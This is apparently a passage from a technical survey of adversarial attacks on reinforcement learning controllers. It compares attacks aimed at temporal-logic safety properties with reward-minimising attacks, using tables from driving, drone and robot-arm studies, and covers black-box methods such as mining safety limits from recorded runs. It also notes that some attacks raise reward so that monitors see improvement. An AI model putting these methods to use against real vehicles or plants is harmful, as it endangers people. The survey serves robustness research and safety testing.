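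They used the violations they found to train the victim further. After 200,000 ordinary training steps, a falsification tool called S-TaLiRo computed ten sequences for the lead car every ten training iterations, and the victim trained on them. For comparison, they trained other victims without an adversary, or against a lead car trained by reinforcement learning. They trained ten policies with each method and tested them on 28,037 scenarios based on recorded traffic from German highways. The table gives the average collision rates.

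| Adversary during training | Braking assistance | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Learned | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0% |

These figures measure how often the trained policies collide in ordinary traffic, not how often attacks succeed, so they are only indirect evidence of how dangerous the sequences were.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned adversary's objective, which is to lower the victim's reward, not necessarily to create danger. This is plausible for cruise control, where the reward also penalises following too closely and driving too slowly. But in the braking task, the victim loses reward only for colliding or driving backwards, exactly the events the specification forbids, so the two adversaries have the same objective. The gap in that task more likely arises because the robustness value gives partial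 credit for near misses. The falsification search also controlled the lead car's starting position, which was random for the learned adversary.

### Fixed sequences and reactive attackers

In a deterministic system with a known starting state, the best fixed sequence works as well as the best reactive attacker, because every state can be predicted in advance. In a random system, a reactive attacker can do better. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a robot left or right with equal probability, and the attacker must then push it further in the same direction to cause a violation. An attacker who sees the robot's position always succeeds, while the best fixed sequence succeeds only half the time.

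Qin and colleagues also point out that a fixed sequence of moves may fail from a different starting position. In their grid example, a pursuer traps a fleeing agent in the top left corner by moving up three times and left twice. If the agent starts in that corner and the pursuer starts in the opposite one, the same five moves no longer catch it. They therefore trained a pursuer that reacts to the agent's position.

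On a 4 × 4 grid, the trained pursuer caught the agent from 163 of 240 starting positions (68%), while pursuers with random policies caught it from about 10%. When Qin and colleagues moved the trained pursuer to a 10 × 10 grid, it caught the agent from only 9% of starting positions, though it still did better than a random pursuer.

### Attackers that change the environment

The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues perturb the environment, not the observation, so their results don't measure how vulnerable a policy is to false observations.

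The search methods would still apply to an observation attack. The input at each step would be a sensor error eₜ of at most ε per feature, and the victim would observe sₜ + eₜ.

Environment attacks also need a different kind of limit. An ε-ball limits how far a false reading can be from the true one, but another vehicle needs driving rules, or it can cause crashes that no driver could avoid. Qin and colleagues write these rules in temporal logic and rank them by priority. If the adversarial car breaks a rule, it receives a penalty instead of the robustness value, and the penalty is larger for higher-priority rules.

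They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA against two hand-written controllers rather than learned policies:

- **Cruise control.** The adversary drives in front and chooses among three accelerations, but must stay between a minimum speed and the speed limit. It caused the car behind to violate its safe distance in about 55% of episodes. An attacker that stored its values in a table did slightly better than one with a deep network (55.8% against 54.8%), but took 4.8 hours instead of 1.9.
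- **Lane change.** The adversary merges into the victim's lane and must be in front of the victim when it does so. It caused a collision in 71% of episodes after 106 training episodes, and in 76% after 371.

Qin and colleagues compare the pursuer with random policies but give no such baseline for the two driving tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the success there came from training.

*Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2020) trains a controller and an attacker against each other, with the attacker again acting on the environment. In one task, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart while the attacker sets the friction of the track and the position of a target that the cart must follow. In another, the attacker drives the lead car in a group of vehicles, and the controller must keep the next car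 within a safe distance.

The attacker tries to minimise a sum of robustness values, and the controller tries to maximise it:

J = Σ R(sₜ, …, sₜ₊ₕ₋₁), summed over t from 0 to H − h

Here R is the robustness value of a window of h steps, and H is the length of the run. In training, h was 10 and H was 40, so each run had 31 overlapping windows. Bortolussi and colleagues chose short windows so that one bad stretch wouldn't penalise a controller for the parts of a run it handled well.

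Summing the window values makes sense for training a controller, but it can mislead an attacker. Suppose every window has a value of 1 without an attack. One attack lowers all 31 windows to 0.4, for a total of 12.4, and causes no violation. Another causes a single violation of −0.3 that affects ten windows and leaves the other 21 at 1, for a total of 18. An attacker who minimises the sum would choose the harmless attack. The running minimum mₜ avoids this problem.

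The windows also don't give the attacker a memory. Its network receives only the current observable state and some random noise, so it can't respond to an earlier event unless that state reflects it.

In 1,000 test runs of the pole task, the trained controller stayed safe every time against its attacker, while a classical controller failed in a few cases. Bortolussi and colleagues say their method offers no worst-case guarantee. The attacker also learned against a controller that was still changing, so measuring how weak the finished controller is would require holding it fixed and training a new attacker from scratch.

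### Attacks that are correlated over time

Two papers from 2026 call their attacks "temporal", referring to the timing of false observations or to how they depend on earlier ones. Neither attack uses a temporal logic formula.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* presents the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer. Its network takes in recent states, perturbations and actions, processes windows of different lengths in parallel, and outputs the next perturbation. It learns from recorded attacks. Each perturbation has an advantage, which is an estimate of how effective it was. The advantage steers the network towards the better perturbations, so it can learn even from mediocre attacks.

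It aims to minimise the victim's total reward, and the paper reports an improvement of about 3% over existing reward-based attacks. A small gain is expected in theory because, if the victim has no memory and the attacker sees the full state, an optimal reward attack needs only the current state. Past perturbations then add nothing to the best possible result, but they can still make a good attack easier to learn, or help when a single image doesn't reveal the full state.

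The same memory could be essential for a property about the order of events. But the network would need a new training signal, and the robustness value can't be used directly. The method takes a logarithm of the victim's reward, which must lie between 0 and 1, and robustness values can be negative.

The Split Temporal Adversary in *STA* attacks driving policies by delaying their sensor data. At each step, it chooses to delay the camera image, delay the numerical data on speed and route, or do nothing. When it attacks, the policy receives a real reading from ten steps earlier for the delayed source and a current reading for the other. It can attack at most 30 times in a run of up to 50 steps.

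The attacker earns a reward only if a collision happens during an attack or soon afterwards. This is close to the property F≤50 *collision*, except that a discount makes later collisions count for less. The reward therefore expresses a specification, but only for one fixed event.

The attacker is limited to 30 attacks, so its best choice depends on how many it has already used. The method accounts for this by including the number of remaining attacks in the attacker's input. But the input leaves out the old readings that the attacker could send, so two situations with the same input can have different outcomes if their stored readings differ.

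The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision in the CARLA simulator. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and DARRL is a training method designed to withstand false observations. The fourth policy uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text.

| Victim | No attack | Strongest other attack | Split Temporal Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
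| PPO | 6.8% | 16.8% | 35.6% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Vision-language policy | 2% | 2% | 62% |

For the first three victims, the strongest other attack was a learned attacker that chooses when to attack and uses projected gradient descent to alter the observation. It did much better than the delays against DARRL. Against SAC, the delays caused three or four more collisions in 250 runs than the learned attacker did, a difference that could easily be chance. Against the vision-language policy, none of the other attacks raised the collision rate above its unattacked level of 2%, so testing with those attacks alone would have missed the weakness.

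## How do property attacks differ from reward-minimising attacks?

Property attacks and reward-minimising attacks solve the same problem and differ only in the attacker's reward. The attacker receives 1 for a violation of the property in a property attack, and the negative of the victim's reward in a reward-minimising attack. Depending on the task, the two attacks can be the same or push the victim in opposite directions.

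### When the two attacks coincide

The two attacks coincide if the victim's expected return (its total reward) falls whenever the violation probability rises, across all the behaviours the attacker can cause. Suppose the victim loses C points for a violation and earns K points from everything else, whatever the attacker does. Without discounting, its expected return is K − C·p, where p is the violation probability, so the attack that minimises the return also maximises p. Freeway has this form because the chicken earns 1 for crossing the road and 0 otherwise.

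The strongest property attack and the strongest reward-minimising attack produce the same behaviour if the behaviour with the highest violation probability also has the lowest return, even if the rest of the two rankings differ.

They disagree in the following case. A vehicle normally advances through a junction, but an attacker can make it wait or rush instead.

| Behaviour | Return | Crash probability |
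|---|---|---|
| Advance | 10 | 0.01 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Rush | 12 | 0.30 |

The reward-minimising attack makes the vehicle wait, which lowers its return from 10 to 0 and removes the small risk of a crash. The property attack makes it rush, which raises the crash probability from 0.01 to 0.30 and the return from 10 to 12. An operator who monitors only the return would see an improvement.

Now suppose the vehicle loses C points when it crashes:

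| Behaviour | Return with C = 0 | C = 20 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 10 | 9.8 | 9 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rush | 12 | 6 | −18 |

A reward-minimising attacker makes the vehicle rush only if 12 − 0.30C is below 0, which requires the penalty C to exceed 40. The vehicle learns not to rush at a much smaller penalty, because advancing earns more than rushing once C exceeds about 6.9. For any penalty between about 6.9 and 40, a well-trained vehicle therefore avoids rushing, but the attacker still makes it wait rather than rush.

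The threshold of 40 for the crash penalty C depends on what the attacker can cause. If no permitted observation makes the vehicle wait, the threshold drops to 6.9. If the attacker can also make it swerve off the road, with a return of −5 and a crash probability of 0.90, both attacks make it swerve even without a crash penalty. Discounting raises the threshold. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash 100 steps away shrinks to 37% of its value, so C would have to exceed about 109 if the other rewards came immediately.

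The four-cell corridor task has several steps but is small enough that we can compute both optimal attacks. Suppose the agent loses one point per move and none for reaching the hazard, and ε is 1.

| Attack | Shown in cell 1 | Shown in cell 2 | Expected number of moves | Hazard probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward-minimising | 0 | 2 | 6.4 | 2/7 |
| Property | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2/3 |

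Both attackers deceive the agent in cell 1. In cell 2, the reward-minimising attacker shows the agent the truth, so the agent usually turns back and keeps losing points. The property attacker sends the agent towards the hazard, which ends the run and stops the losses. The two attacks become the same once the penalty for reaching the hazard exceeds 9 points.

### Can a reward-decreasing attack guarantee a violation?

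In 2024, Jiang and colleagues stated as a theorem that an attack designed to decrease the victim's reward cannot guarantee a safety violation. In their setting, the victim's reward at each step is the robustness value of its specification, F φ_g ∧ G φ_c, for the run so far. This is the smaller of two numbers:

- A is the best goal value so far. It is negative until the victim reaches its goal.
- B is the lowest safety value so far. It is positive until the victim violates its safety constraint.

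Early in a run, A is negative and B is positive, so A determines the reward. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who minimises the reward at that step will keep the victim from its goal but may not make it less safe.

The theorem is true as worded, because the vehicle at the junction is already a counterexample to any such guarantee. But the proof is weaker, because it assumes that B stays positive whichever false observation the attacker chooses, which is close to assuming that no violation can happen. Suppose A is −0.5 and B is 0.3. A is a running maximum, so the attacker can't push it below −0.5. But if the attacker can drive the victim 0.6 metres into a hazard, B and the reward both drop to −0.6, so a reward-decreasing attacker would choose this violation.

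The proof also covers only a single step. Over a longer run, B can never recover after a violation, so the victim's reward stays negative even if the victim later reaches its goal. An attacker who plans ahead and can't keep the victim from its goal therefore has a reason to cause a violation first.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their Safety Violation Attack doesn't guarantee a violation in every run either.

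### Violation rates in four environments

Jiang and colleagues also compared the attacks in experiments. They trained a policy for each of four tasks:

- **PointGoal.** A simulated robot must reach a target area and avoid three hazards.
- **CarCircle.** A car must reach a set speed on a circular track without hitting the wall.
- **DC motor.** A controller must turn a motor to a target angle and avoid two unsafe angles.
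- **Bicycle.** A controller must bring a simple vehicle model to a target speed and steering angle while avoiding two unsafe regions.

The paper compares the Safety Violation Attack with three others. A gradient attack lowers the victim's estimated future reward. A learned attacker, as in Zhang et al. (2021), trains on the negative of the victim's reward. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) changes the victim's action as much as possible, so it targets the reward only indirectly. Without an attack, every policy violated its constraint in less than 2% of runs.

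The table gives the percentage of 500 runs at ε = 0.15 that ended in a violation. The fair comparison is between the three competing attacks and the black-box version of the Safety Violation Attack, because none of the four had access to the victim's policy or the transition function.

| Task | Safety Violation Attack, white-box | Safety Violation Attack, black-box | Gradient | Learned | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
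| PointGoal | 74.6% | 38.6% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| CarCircle | 90.4% | 19.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| DC motor | 46.0% | 22.4% | 18.0% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| Bicycle | 46.2% | 28.8% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 20.0% |

The black-box version caused more violations than any competitor in all four tasks and at all four values of ε that Jiang and colleagues tried. Its lead is large in PointGoal, but at ε = 0.15 it is only 2.4 percentage points in CarCircle and 1.2 in the motor task, which could easily be chance in 500 runs. The two reward-decreasing attacks also caused many violations as a side effect. In the bicycle task, they caused violations in 23% and 21.2% of runs.

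Jiang and colleagues report how often the victim reached its goal rather than how much reward it earned. In PointGoal with ε = 0.15, the victim reached its goal in 88% of runs under the gradient attack and 84% under the learned attacker. The rate fell to 50.4% under the black-box Safety Violation Attack and 19.6% under the white-box version, partly because a run ends at the first violation.

Even so, an effective reward-minimising attack should keep the victim from its goal in far more than 12% or 16% of runs. The Safety Violation Attack probably lowered the victim's reward by more than the two attacks designed for that purpose, since a violation also lowers the robustness value. A likely reason for those two attacks' weakness is that Jiang and colleagues required every attack to meet their condition on φ_g, which rules out many ways of misdirecting the victim. The experiment therefore compares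 a property attack with weak reward-decreasing attacks and doesn't show how many violations the strongest reward-decreasing attack would cause.

### Raising the reward to make a policy unsafe

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies policies trained by safe reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping the expected cost, a separate count of safety violations, below a limit κ. The paper calls a policy tempting if it gets more reward than the best policy within the limit. Every tempting policy must therefore break the limit, because no policy within it can get more reward than the best one.

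They then argue that the best policy lies exactly on the safety boundary, with an expected cost of κ. In the vehicle example, let the cost be the crash probability and κ be 0.05. A vehicle that always advances has a cost of 0.01, which is below the limit. A vehicle that rushes in 13.8% of runs and advances in the rest has a cost of 0.05 and a higher return, 10.28. Mixing in a tempting policy this way improves any policy with a cost below κ, as long as a tempting policy exists. The mixed policy must be able to choose at random at the start of a run and remember its choice.

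This argument motivates two attacks:

- The **maximum-cost attack** chooses false observations to make the expected cost as high as possible. If the policy is already on the boundary, any increase breaks the limit.
- The **maximum-reward attack** makes the expected reward as high as possible. No policy within the limit earns more than the best one, so an attack that raises the best policy's reward must push its cost above the limit.

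The second result holds only if the victim is already optimal. For example, if a vehicle waits when it should advance, an attack that makes it advance raises its return from 0 to 10 and leaves its crash probability within the limit.

To compute the attacks, Liu and colleagues train a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the future cost Q_c(s, a) of taking action a in state s. A second critic estimates the future reward. In each state, the maximum-cost attack searches for

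the ŝ in B(s) that maximises the average of Q_c(s, a) over the actions a that the victim may take on observing ŝ

The maximum-reward attack does the same with the reward critic. Both critics evaluate actions as if the attack stopped after the current step, so they can miss attacks that require several lies in a row. Suppose Left in cell 2 of the corridor always led back to cell 1. An unattacked agent in cell 2 would then be safe, so both actions in cell 1 would have an estimated cost of 0. These estimates would show no benefit from lying in cell 1, although the optimal attack would still reach the hazard with probability 2/3.

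Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for running fast but must stay within a corridor and below a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The table gives the average reward and cost per run, separated by a slash. The last column comes from a separate test of a minimum-reward attack on four of the tasks.

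| Task | No attack | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | Minimum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 | 497 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 | 265 / 0.0 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 | 498 / 0.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 | 68 / 1.2 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 | – |
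| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 | – |

In the four tasks where Liu and colleagues tried all three attacks, the minimum-reward attack lowered the reward substantially and left the cost near zero. The maximum-reward attack raised both. This is the pattern of the vehicle at the junction, now in trained neural networks. (For the two ant tasks, the separate test appears to have started from slightly lower unattacked rewards, so those comparisons are less exact.)

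In Car-Run, MAD lowered the reward to 501 but produced a cost of only 0.04, while random noise within the same limit produced a cost of 16.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attack that lowers the reward may keep the victim away from dangerous regions. In Drone-Circle, however, MAD produced a cost of 42.0, more than either of their own attacks.

These attacks also fall short of the optimum. An exact maximum-cost attack would have at least as high a cost as any other permitted attack, but in three tasks the maximum-reward attack had a clearly higher cost than the maximum-cost attack tested. An exact maximum-reward attack could never lower the reward, because the attacker can always leave the agent's observations unchanged. The one tested lowered it sharply in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle.

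The boundary argument doesn't fully explain why the policies were so vulnerable. Liu and colleagues trained them with a cost limit of 5, but in four of the six tasks the average cost without an attack was below 1.4. In the Run tasks, speed offers a more direct explanation. A robot moving at the fastest permitted speed needs to go only slightly faster to break the rule, and it can then break it at almost every step. In Car-Run, where a training run lasted 200 steps, the attacks produced a cost of 184.

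### Expected cost and temporal formulas

Expected cost is a simpler target than a temporal logic formula. It is the expected sum of the costs at each step, and each cost depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A critic can learn to estimate this sum with standard methods.

Cost measures how long the victim is unsafe, not how likely it is to become unsafe. Suppose one attack makes a robot unsafe for 100 steps in 10% of runs, and another makes it unsafe for two steps in 90% of runs. A maximum-cost attacker would choose the first attack because its expected cost is 10, compared with 1.8 for the second. An attacker who wants to break the rule "never be unsafe" would choose the second because it breaks the rule in more runs.

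A reported average cost therefore only loosely constrains the violation probability. In Drone-Circle, the maximum-cost attack produced an average cost of 24.1. If each unsafe step costs 1 and a run lasts at most 300 steps, as in training, the violation probability could be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

For an "always safe" rule, the two measures agree if the cost, like the property attacker's reward, is undiscounted and equals 1 at the first violation, which ends the run, and 0 before then. For a formula about the order of events, the cost would also have to depend on the automaton's state.

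### Aiming at a chosen behaviour

*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also argues that reward is too general a target. In its example, a robot collects coins in a room that contains a bomb. An attack that minimises the robot's reward leads it away from the coins, but not necessarily into the bomb.

Their attack describes the desired behaviour through preferences instead of a formula. A person compares pairs of short recordings and says which is closer to what they want, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. Three further components then train together:

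1. An intention policy learns to earn a high reward from this model. It shows how the victim would act if it wanted what the attacker wants.
2. The adversary learns false observations that make the victim's choice of actions resemble the intention policy's.
3. A weighting function gives more importance to the states where a good match helps the attack most.

Bai and colleagues tested RAT on simulated robot arms, with a program supplying the preferences instead of a person. In one set of tasks, the attacker had to make the arm move an object to within 5 cm of a place far from the intended one. In the other, the attacker had to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it.

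The main baseline was the learned attacker by Zhang and colleagues, trained on a reward for the attacker's chosen behaviour instead of the negative of the victim's reward. One version took this reward from the preference model, and another used the true reward. The table shows the average success rate over four tasks in each set.

| Tasks | Learned attacker, preference model | Learned attacker, true reward | RAT |
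|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object elsewhere | 17.9% | 74.9% | 81.6% |
| Doing the opposite | 23.3% | 39.8% | 96.5% |

An attacker can have the right objective and still fail. Given the true reward, the learned attacker made a trained arm lock a door in only 8% of runs, while RAT did so in 99%. A property attack can therefore have a low success rate because its search is poor, even when the property is easy to achieve. All three attackers had the same targets, so these results don't compare targeted attacks with reward-minimising ones.

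RAT can also cause behaviour that reward minimisation would not favour. Bai and colleagues used it to make a simulated walker appear to dance with one leg raised. They also made a simulated cheetah run backwards, but the reward-minimising attacker of Zhang and colleagues had already achieved something close to that.

Preferences are easier to provide than a formula, but less exact. The reward model scores each state and action and adds up the scores, so, like expected cost, it cannot easily capture the order of events. The method does not compute the probability that a formula holds.

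### Attacks on teams of agents

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extended the comparison to teams of agents that share a task and a reward. Each agent must keep its own safety cost below a limit. The attacker can falsify the observations of only some agents, and the others may compensate, for example by moving out of the way of an agent that behaves dangerously.

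To take this into account, the MinMax attack first searches for actions of the compromised agents that have the highest estimated value when the other agents respond in the worst way for the attacker. It then looks for false observations within ε that make the compromised agents act close to this. The MinMax-C version uses a cost critic, and MinMax-R uses a reward critic. They are the team counterparts of the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

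The table shows reward and cost for a simulated hand that six agents control together to turn an object. The attacker compromises three agents with ε = 0.06. The rows are four algorithms for training safe teams.

| Victim | No attack | Random noise | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66.1 | 497 / 128.8 | 528 / 122.6 | 551 / 117.9 | 538 / 129.8 | 567 / 122.5 |
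| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0.0 | 597 / 0.0 | 624 / 18.6 | 641 / 9.4 | 627 / 21.4 | 653 / 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7.2 | 610 / 8.1 | 630 / 20.8 | 652 / 15.8 | 635 / 26.3 | 661 / 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 26.9 | 502 / 46.9 | 547 / 42.2 | 574 / 46.7 | 552 / 46.8 | 586 / 50.1 |

One of the two MinMax versions has the highest cost in every row, and both leave the reward above its unattacked level. An attack can therefore make teams less safe without lowering their reward, too. The advantage over the older attacks is modest, though. Against MAPPO-Lag, the costs of 21.4 and 18.6 have standard deviations of more than 9. Against MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise raises the cost almost as much as the best attack, but it also lowers the reward.

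Planning for the other agents' most unhelpful response is cautious. Their policies don't change during the attack, so their reactions are part of the environment, and the strongest attack would plan for their actual reactions. The attacker's problem is then an ordinary MDP again, in which each action is a set of false observations for the compromised agents.

Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the increase in cost after a single attacked step. The bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents. The measured cost grew more slowly against MAPPO-Lag, where MinMax-C produced a cost of 8.3 with one compromised agent and 21.4 with three, about 2.6 times as much rather than the nine times that quadratic growth would give. They did not test an attack that directly minimises the team's reward.

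### When a lower cost means more damage

Total cost can be misleading when an attack ends runs early. Suppose one attack puts a drone outside its safe region for 60 of 300 steps. Another puts it outside for 20 steps and then makes it crash at step 40. The total costs are 60 and 20, so the first attack appears worse, although the drone survives it. Cost per step reverses the ranking, at 0.2 for the first attack and 0.5 for the second.

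*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* found this effect in Drone-Circle. The average cost per run rose from 27.2 at ε = 0.01 to 54.8 at ε = 0.05, then fell to 43.2 at ε = 0.10. The cost per step rose from 0.092 at ε = 0.01 to 0.264 at ε = 0.20, so the attack had not become weaker. Over the same range, the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

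The victim in that test was a policy released by Liu and colleagues, so early endings may also explain some of the low costs and rewards in their Drone-Circle results, which they report only as totals per run.

The study recommends reporting the total cost together with the cost per step and the share of runs that end early. The cost per step isn't enough alone, because a drone that crashes before it leaves the safe region has a cost of 0 by either measure. In the study's driving simulator, collisions and leaving the road also end the run but add no cost. A violation probability avoids this problem if the formula counts these events as violations. Otherwise, an attack that causes an early crash can make the policy look safer.

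The same experiments show how little the reward may reveal. In the driving simulator, the average return was 246.7 at the largest ε, compared with 256.5 without an attack, while the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93. In Drone-Run, the return rose from 829 to 964 as ε increased, and the cost rose from 8.7 to 256.1. (Without an attack the return was 1,137, so a monitor that knew the normal level could still have noticed a change.)

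### Both optima on the same policy

None of these experiments compares the exact property attack with the exact reward-minimising attack. Liu and colleagues use critics that ignore later attacks, Jiang and colleagues look one step ahead, and Bai and colleagues give all their attackers the same target. Gross and colleagues compute the exact property attack but compare it with FGSM, which does not minimise the reward. Their only comparison with a reward-based method uses Freeway, where the reward and the property coincide.

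The taxi environment would be a suitable test case for comparing the two attacks. The attacked MDP is the same for both, so a model checker could compute the highest probability of a property and the lowest expected reward from one model. Measuring the property's probability and the expected reward under each attack would give four numbers, as in the corridor example.

However, the reward would need a deadline or a discount. The taxi loses at least 21 points at every ordinary step, and an attack on the single feature *done* can keep it driving forever with probability 0.44. Without a deadline or a discount, its expected total reward would then have no lower limit, so a reward-minimising attacker would prefer this to making the taxi run out of fuel, where it loses 1,500 points once and the run ends.

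## What can an attacker do without the model, the policy or the specification?

The exact attack requires a complete model of the environment, which an outsider usually doesn't have. An attack on a property can draw on three kinds of knowledge:

- the **dynamics** of the environment, meaning which states each action can lead to and with what probability;
- the **policy**, either through its weights, which give the attacker gradients, or through queries, which only show the action for a given observation;
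- the **property** that the attacker wants the victim to violate.

The exact method needs full knowledge of the dynamics and the property, but it only has to query the policy. Jiang and colleagues designed versions of their Safety Violation Attack for attackers who lack the dynamics, the policy or both, though all of these attackers know the victim's specification. In 2026, Jialiang Fan and the same three researchers dropped that assumption in two papers. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, released in February, they learn a score for how unsafe a state is. In *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, presented in May, they recover a temporal logic formula from recorded runs.

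The table shows what each attack needs. A substitute policy is a network that the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's.

| Attack | Dynamics | Policy | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | transition probabilities | queries | formula |
| Property impact attack | transition probabilities | gradients | formula |
| Learned attacker, rewarded for violations | practice runs against the victim | queries | formula |
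| Maximum-cost attack | practice runs | gradients | critic trained on the cost signal |
| Safety Violation Attack, white-box | transition function | gradients | formula |
| Safety Violation Attack, grey-box (policy known) | learned adversary | gradients | formula |
| Safety Violation Attack, grey-box (dynamics known) | transition function | substitute policy | formula |
| Safety Violation Attack, black-box | learned adversary | substitute policy | formula |
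| Mining-guided attack, black-box | learned adversary | substitute policy | template fitted to safe runs |
| Demonstration-guided attack | learned dynamics model | substitute policy | learned constraint score |

The black-box attackers still need access to the victim's environment or a simulator of it, because they train their networks by running their own policies there. This is a strong requirement for an attack on a real vehicle or plant.

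### Replacing the policy and the dynamics

The white-box Safety Violation Attack uses the dynamics to pick a harmful target action and the policy's gradients to find a false observation that makes the policy take that action. Jiang and colleagues replace each part separately.

An attacker who doesn't know the dynamics uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls the system directly and learns to satisfy F ¬φ_c, the negation of the safety constraint G φ_c. The attacker then tries to make the victim take the action this adversary would take in the current state. An attacker who doesn't know the policy trains a substitute on the victim's specification and computes gradients from the substitute, hoping that observations that mislead it also mislead the victim.

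The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended in a violation at ε = 0.15.

| Task | Both known | Only policy known | Only dynamics known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 74.6% | 62.4% | 52.0% | 38.6% |
| CarCircle | 90.4% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 19.2% |
| DC motor | 46.0% | 41.2% | 24.4% | 22.4% |
| Bicycle | 46.2% | 38.6% | 35.6% | 28.8% |

Without either kind of knowledge, the attack caused about half as many violations as the white-box version in PointGoal and the motor task, 62% as many in the bicycle task, and 21% as many in CarCircle.

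In CarCircle, removing only the attacker's access to the dynamics cut the violation rate from 90.4% to 32.6%. Both attackers use the victim's own gradients, so the drop must come from the target actions. The adversary learns to choose these actions while it has full control of the car, so it may pick ones that no permitted observation can provoke. The white-box attacker had the highest violation rate in all four tasks at every ε, even though it looks only one step ahead, while the adversary learns from whole runs and could in principle discover a route around a wall.

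Jiang and colleagues conclude that knowing the dynamics helps the attacker more than knowing the policy when ε is small, and less when ε is large. Their explanation is that few false observations can produce the target action when ε is small, so accurate gradients help little. The claim about large ε has good support at ε = 0.15, where knowing the policy adds 10.4 percentage points more than knowing the dynamics in PointGoal and 16.8 more in the motor task. The claim about small ε rests on leads of 0.8 to 2.4 points at ε = 0.01, each of which could be due to chance.

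A substitute can satisfy the same specification as the victim and still behave differently. Suppose the victim passes an obstacle on the left, while the substitute passes it on the right. If a false observation makes both turn left, the substitute moves towards the obstacle and the victim moves further away from it.

To train the substitute, the attacker also needs to know what the designers trained the victim to do. Jiang and colleagues consider training a substitute impractical if the designers used a hand-written reward that the attacker doesn't know. An attacker with recordings of the victim could instead train a network to imitate its actions, which requires no reward.

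### Fitting a formula to safe runs

In the mining-guided attack, the attacker knows the type of task and the meaning of a few state variables, but not the limits that the victim must respect. Fan and colleagues recover these limits as follows:

1. The attacker writes a template by hand, such as G(v < p), where v is the speed and p an unknown limit.
2. It records runs of the victim and discards every run in which the cost signal shows a violation.
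3. It computes the robustness value of each remaining run for the current p. If any value is zero or negative, it loosens the limit. Otherwise it tightens the limit.
4. It stops when the smallest robustness value is positive but below a small tolerance.

(The printed algorithm leaves out the word "positive" in step 4, so it would stop after its first loosening step even if a safe run still violated the formula.)

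Suppose the true speed limit is 2.00 m/s and the attacker has five safe runs. The table shows each run's robustness value for three candidate limits.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed (m/s) | 1.62 | 1.85 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| Robustness for p = 1.80 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Robustness for p = 2.20 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Robustness for p = 1.92 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

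A limit of 1.80 is too tight, because runs 2 and 4 exceed it. A limit of 2.20 leaves every run a wide margin. With a tolerance of 0.02, the search can stop at 1.92, just above the fastest run and 0.08 below the true limit. An attack that pushes the victim to 1.95 m/s would then violate the mined formula without exceeding the true limit. Fan and colleagues define an attack as effective if it violates the mined formula, so this attack would count as effective.

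The other four runs don't affect the result. If the victim were more cautious and never exceeded 1.20 m/s, the fit would return a limit of about 1.20. The method measures the victim's behavior, which reveals the rule only if the victim often comes close to breaking it.

Safe reinforcement learning tends to produce such victims, since speed or position near the limit often earns more reward. From 100 recorded runs per task, Fan and colleagues obtained these limits:

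| Task | True rule | Mined formula, always true |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | position x between −1 and 1 m | −1.0086 < x < 1.0086 |
| Swimmer | speed below 0.2282 m/s | speed < 0.2265 |
| Swimmer | position y between −1 and 1 m | −0.9358 ≤ y ≤ 1.0129 |
| PointGoal | at least 0.05 m from every obstacle | every proximity reading < 0.9218 |

The mined speed limit falls slightly below the true one, as in the worked example. Both limits on x and the upper limit on y are slightly too loose. Safe runs don't require a limit beyond 1 m, so the fitting must have stopped before the limits were tight. The PointGoal formula uses sensor readings rather than metres, so its threshold can't be compared directly with the true rule.

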